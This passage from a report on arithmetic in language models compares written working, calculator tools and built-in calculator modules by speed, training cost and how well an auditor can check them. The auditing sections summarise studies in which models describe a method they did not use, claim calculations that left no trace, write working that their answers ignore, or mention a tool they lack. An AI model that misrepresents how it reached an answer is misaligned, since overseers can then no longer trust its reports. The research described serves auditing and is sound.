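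Even an online calculator takes up only a small part of the total time. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran Toolformer on maths problems with the online calculator Wolfram Alpha. Running the language model took about 88% of the time on one machine and 77% on another with a faster graphics chip, leaving about 12% and 23% for the calculator and everything else. By contrast, when they had a model search a large collection of documents, the search took more than 80% of the time.

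A tool call can still waste time on the graphics chip, because it interrupts the model's reply. Abhyankar and colleagues found that a model called the calculator almost four times per problem, and that the text was already 1,422 tokens long on average when it did. The usual serving software treated each call as the end of the reply and discarded the intermediate results for the text so far, so the model had to process all of that text again when the calculator's result came back. In a mixture of six kinds of task, from calculator calls to image generation, this repeated work took up 37–40% of the model's computing time.

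The software could instead keep the intermediate results in the graphics chip's memory during the call. Abhyankar and colleagues compare the memory that each choice wastes, multiplied by the time for which it wastes it:

waste from keeping = length of the call × memory for this text

waste from discarding = time to process the text again × (memory for this text + memory for other users' texts)

A calculator call takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, much less than reprocessing 1,422 tokens, so it is clearly better to keep the results of the earlier processing in GPU memory during the call. When a call waits half a minute for a person to reply, it may be better to discard those results or move them to CPU memory. A system that chooses the least wasteful option for each call handled 1.6 to 2 times as many requests as the usual software at similar speed.

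The network processes a tool's result quickly because it handles the tokens in parallel. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), tool output made up 37–51% of all tokens, but running the tools took less than 4% of the total time.

Delays get longer when code needs a new sandbox, an isolated environment that stops a program from harming the rest of the computer. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents on 144 tasks, setting up the sandbox and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, about as much as the model's work (40–45%). *SpecBox* (2026) attributes much of the delay to agent software that usually starts preparing a sandbox only after the model has finished writing its request. It proposes predicting which sandbox the model will need and preparing it in advance. A simple calculator doesn't need a sandbox because it accepts only numbers and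 operators.

Dietz and Klakow are therefore right that a tool call takes longer than their module. Most of the extra time goes into writing the request, rereading the text if the software has discarded its earlier computation, and sometimes starting a sandbox or waiting for the internet, rather than into transferring data. In the running example, a built-in calculator would save about 80 milliseconds at the speed of a small model. That is hard to notice for one multiplication, but it adds up over thousands of calculations in a row.

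### Who pays for training

A developer who prompts a finished model to write out steps or call a calculator doesn't have to train anything. The company that made the model has already paid to train it in these skills, and its customers share that cost through the token price.

The other methods need training before they save any tokens. The Integrated Gated Calculator took only a few days to train on one graphics chip, but a developer who moves to a newer model would have to train it again and perhaps redesign its digit layout. An external calculator would need at most a new description. A large model would need the new token in its pretraining to use BitTokens, so only a company that trains its own models could easily adopt the method.

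## Can an observer tell how the answer was reached?

Anyone with a calculator can check that 74,829 × 6,153 is 460,422,837. An auditor often has a harder job, because a figure in a report may appear without the numbers behind it. Suppose a chatbot writes that a warehouse holds 460,422,837 screws. To trace that figure, the auditor needs to find out:

- whether the model calculated anything or just wrote a plausible number
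- which operands and which operation it used
- whether the figure depends on the result of that calculation

The table by Dietz and Klakow covers the calculation and the use of its result but has no separate row for the operands. They need their own check, because an exact multiplication of 74,892 by 6,153 is still the wrong calculation. Each method leaves the auditor with different evidence:

| Evidence | Did a calculation take place? | Which operands and operation? | Does the answer depend on the result? |
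|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Written working | Yes, if the working is visible | As written | Only a test with altered steps can show this |
| Log of a tool call | Yes | Exact | Probably, if the numbers match |
| Readings from a built-in calculator | Yes, but it runs for every question | Digit and operation probabilities | Gate values give an indication |

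### An answer with no working

An observer can learn almost nothing from a right answer about how the model reached it. The model may have memorised the product, combined several rough rules or done something like long multiplication in its hidden states. Wrong answers can be more informative. Bie and colleagues could recognise misaligned operands from the wrong sums alone, but only because those errors followed a pattern.

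A model can answer many problems correctly with a flawed method. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models doing arithmetic without written steps treated every operation as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

Asking a model how it got an answer doesn't reliably show how it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

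Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the addition internally without any such guide. Its explanation therefore accurately describes how people add but not how this model did.

The researchers also asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily work out. The model wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no sign of one inside the network. This is weaker evidence than the addition result because their method captures only a fraction of the network's computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours of human work, so an auditor couldn't use the method routinely.

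A model may also hold a number in its hidden states without using it to reach the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this on word problems of the form a + b − c, in a model that runs its input through the same layers several times. When the researchers replaced the internal trace of the answer with one from another problem, the written digit changed to match in 90% of 2,000 pairs. When they replaced the trace of a + b instead, the digit changed in only 1.7%.

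An observer can sometimes recover an intermediate sum from a model's hidden states even if the model never used it. In 30 + 30 − 12, the intermediate sum is 60 and the answer is 48. If the model reaches 48 another way, an observer who can read both 48 and 12 in the hidden states can still add them to get 60.

### Do the written steps lead to the answer?

Written working gives an observer operands, operations and intermediate results to check. If every step is right, the answer is right, whether or not the model used those steps. But the observer may also want to know whether the steps produced the answer, for example to find the cause of an error or to judge whether the model will handle the next problem the same way.

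An observer can test whether a model uses its written working by changing a number in it and letting the model continue. In the running example, the observer could replace the partial product 224,487 with 224,490. A model that adds up the written lines will then get 460,422,840, while one that finds its answer in some other way may still write 460,422,837.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on products of two two-digit numbers. Their prompt required long multiplication in a fixed layout, so for 39 × 44 the model wrote the partial products, 156 and 1,560, and then their sum, 1,716. They changed one partial product by between 1 and 9 and had the model write the sum again, then did the same with the other partial product. If the new sum reflected the change in either case, they counted the model as using its working.

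| Model | Sum follows the written partial products | Working adds up, but the sum doesn't come from it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% | 7.9% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | 15.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 23.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.6% | 40.3% | 80.5% |

The cases in the third column are the most likely to mislead an auditor, because the working looks consistent but the model didn't rely on it. Qwen3-14B was the most accurate of the four models and had the largest share of these cases. Hong and colleagues don't draw a general conclusion about model size from this, since they tested only one larger model on one task.

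The opposite mismatch also occurs. In 26.2% of Llama's cases, the sum depended on the partial products but the written addition was wrong. Qwen3-8B made this kind of error on 62 × 79. It wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340 correctly but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

These shares are approximate. Hong and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the outcome of the test from the hidden states, and it was right 83–91% of the time across their three tasks. Their rule also counts every sum that doesn't match the change as recalled from memory, including those where the model tried to add the changed numbers and made a mistake. Such mistakes may explain many of Llama's cases, since Llama got only about a third of the products right.

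Training can make a model rely more on its written steps. Hong and colleagues rewarded models for right answers and for agreement between the written steps and the classifier's reading of the hidden states. On problems where that agreement improved, changing a partial product changed the output 29.0% of the time before training and 72.0% after. Accuracy also rose, from 76.3% to 84.7% for Qwen3-8B with the best training method. The improvement did not carry over to the other tasks they studied, which involved facts and multiple-choice questions.

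### When a model needs its steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024). They gave models short chains of single-digit arithmetic, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models had to find that B is 5 before they could find that A is 6, and they wrote out each step.

Researchers trained classifiers to read A and B from the hidden states at every layer and token, to see when the model worked out each value. Across nine models, the best classifier could identify A in only 18–26% of problems before the written steps began, but in 93–100% after that point. B takes only one addition, and the classifiers could identify it in advance in 29–67% of problems, so the models may have worked out this easier value early in some problems.

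Kudo and colleagues then copied hidden states from one problem into another. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states for the written steps often changed the final answer, while replacing those for the question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the latest lines containing the values it needed. The researchers conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, at least in these controlled problems.

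The two studies can both be right because their problems differ in how much the model needs written steps. Kudo and colleagues designed their problems to require written steps, and they warn that simpler tasks may give a different result. There are only 8,100 two-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, and a capable model may know many of the answers or be able to work them out in a single pass, in which case it doesn't need the steps it is told to write.

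An experiment on a different task supports this explanation. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked 25 models to track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and write down the arrangement after each one. Without written steps, the capable models did no better than guessing once there were four or more swaps. Xin then replaced one of the written arrangements with a wrong one. Qwen3-14B continued from the wrong arrangement in 97% of cases before its final training as an assistant and in nearly 100% afterwards. On two-digit multiplication, the same model followed the changed numbers less than half the time.

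The smallest Qwen model Xin tested followed the change only 16–18% of the time, mostly because it couldn't reliably track the boxes. A low score on this kind of test may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a hidden method that bypasses the working.

The running example, 74,829 × 6,153, is closer to the box puzzle than to 39 × 44. Baherwani and colleagues report that even the most advanced models can't do five-digit products without written steps, so a model that gets the right answer after long working has probably used that working. But the working may not include the whole calculation, because earlier experiments showed that models can also benefit from filler tokens and from tokens that no person can read.

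A wrong step followed by a right answer is a sign that the written steps may not have produced the answer. If the working gives the top line as 224,478 and the total is still 460,422,837, the total can't have come from the written lines, which add up to 460,422,828. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites research in which models made errors in their steps and still answered correctly, which suggests that they used computation they did not show.

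### Copying the last number

The step from the end of the working to the stated answer needs a separate check. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examined this step in three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on word problems from *GSM8K*. When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the working 96–97% of the time. Among wrong answers, the match rate was 91–96%.

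Liu then edited completed written steps and had the models write only the final answer. When the edited steps had a wrong number after the correct result, the Qwen and Llama models copied the wrong number 87–95% of the time, and the Gemma model did so 12–19% of the time.

In another test, Liu kept the intermediate steps correct but replaced the final result with a wrong number. Qwen, which had solved all these problems before the edit, got 7.6% right. When Liu instead cut the working off just before the result, Qwen got 39.9% right. The steps therefore contained useful information that the model did not use when it had a final number to copy. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective about what they copied.

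This affects how to test whether the answer depends on the written working. Suppose an auditor changes a partial product in a finished working, leaves the total alone and finds that the model still gives the old answer. The model may have copied the total, in which case the test shows nothing about how it originally calculated that total. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model write the sum again after each change.

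### When the working is hidden

Companies that sell reasoning models often hide the working or show only a summary of it. In Ni's test of Gemini 3 with high thinking, for example, nearly all the output was hidden. The auditor may still know how many tokens were hidden, and a large count is a sign that the model did some work, but it doesn't reveal the operands or the steps. A summary such as "multiplied by each digit and added the results" doesn't let anyone check the carries. The auditor also can't edit hidden working, so the test with changed partial products is impossible.

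Hong and colleagues measured how much can be lost when a reader sees only the final reply. Their test used multiple-choice questions instead of arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, and a larger model judged whether the reply showed any awareness of the hint. They used two reasoning models whose full working they could read. The percentages below cover only the cases in which the hint seemed to have influenced the answer:

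| Model | Working or reply acknowledges the hint | Visible reply acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63% | 22% |

In both models, most of the acknowledgements were in the part that a commercial service might hide. Even with full access, a mention of the hint does not show that the model used it. In 60% of all Qwen3-8B's answers, the text acknowledged a hint that seemed to have had no influence, though the judge's definition was lenient and counted even a rejection of the hint.

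### What a tool log records

A log of the running example would contain the exact request, 74829 * 6153, and the result, 460422837. If the log is empty, the auditor learns that the model didn't use the tool.

The log has to come from the software that ran the calculation, because a model can mention a tool it doesn't have, as DeepSeek V3 did.

If the number in the reply matches the tool's result in the log, the model probably copied it, but a model that could multiply the numbers on its own would write the same digits. A developer can check by repeating the request with a false result, such as 460,422,839. If the false number appears in the reply, the answer depends on the tool. If the model gives the right number, it has either checked the result or ignored it. Developers don't need this test when software inserts the result directly into the reply.

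The log doesn't show why the model chose that calculation. The small model that Strauss and colleagues trained called the calculator for nearly every problem but hadn't learned to judge when a calculation was risky. Its log would look the same as that of a model that judged the risk each time.

The log also doesn't show where the operands came from. If the stock list gives 6,135 screws per box and the model misreads it as 6,153, the log will show a correct multiplication of the wrong numbers. The log will also look correct if 12,000 screws are missing and the model fails to subtract them. To catch these mistakes, the auditor has to compare the request with the source documents.

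### Reading a built-in calculator

The Integrated Gated Calculator reads its operands as a probability for each digit, so someone with access to the network can see which numbers and which operation it is about to use. Dietz and Klakow call the module highly interpretable for this reason. These values are much easier to understand than the helices and partial rules inside an ordinary network.

They could also help explain errors. If the module had read the second digit of 74,829 as a 9, the auditor would know that the mistake happened before the calculation. If every digit was right and the reply was still wrong, the mistake happened afterwards. Dietz and Klakow don't break down the module's roughly 1% of wrong answers this way.

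The calculator runs for every question, so the auditor learns little from the fact that it ran. To find out whether the result affected the answer, the auditor has to look at the gate values. High values at 460, 422 and 837 would suggest that the model used the product, while values near zero would suggest that Llama produced the number itself.

A high gate value doesn't prove that the model used the module's result in its reply. The module adds its result after the first of Llama's 32 layers, and the other 31 could in principle override it. Giving the writing part a false product and seeing whether the reply changes would test this directly, but Dietz and Klakow don't report such a test. They also tried the module only on simple templates, so it's unclear how informative gate values would be for a long report with many numbers.

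OccamLLM makes part of the audit easier because the value of its switch shows which numbers came straight from the exact component. The auditor can also read the chosen operation and the operands from the parser.

These readings exist only inside the system that runs the model. Someone using a chatbot over the internet would see only 460,422,837, as with direct answering, unless the company recorded the operands and gate values and released them with the reply.
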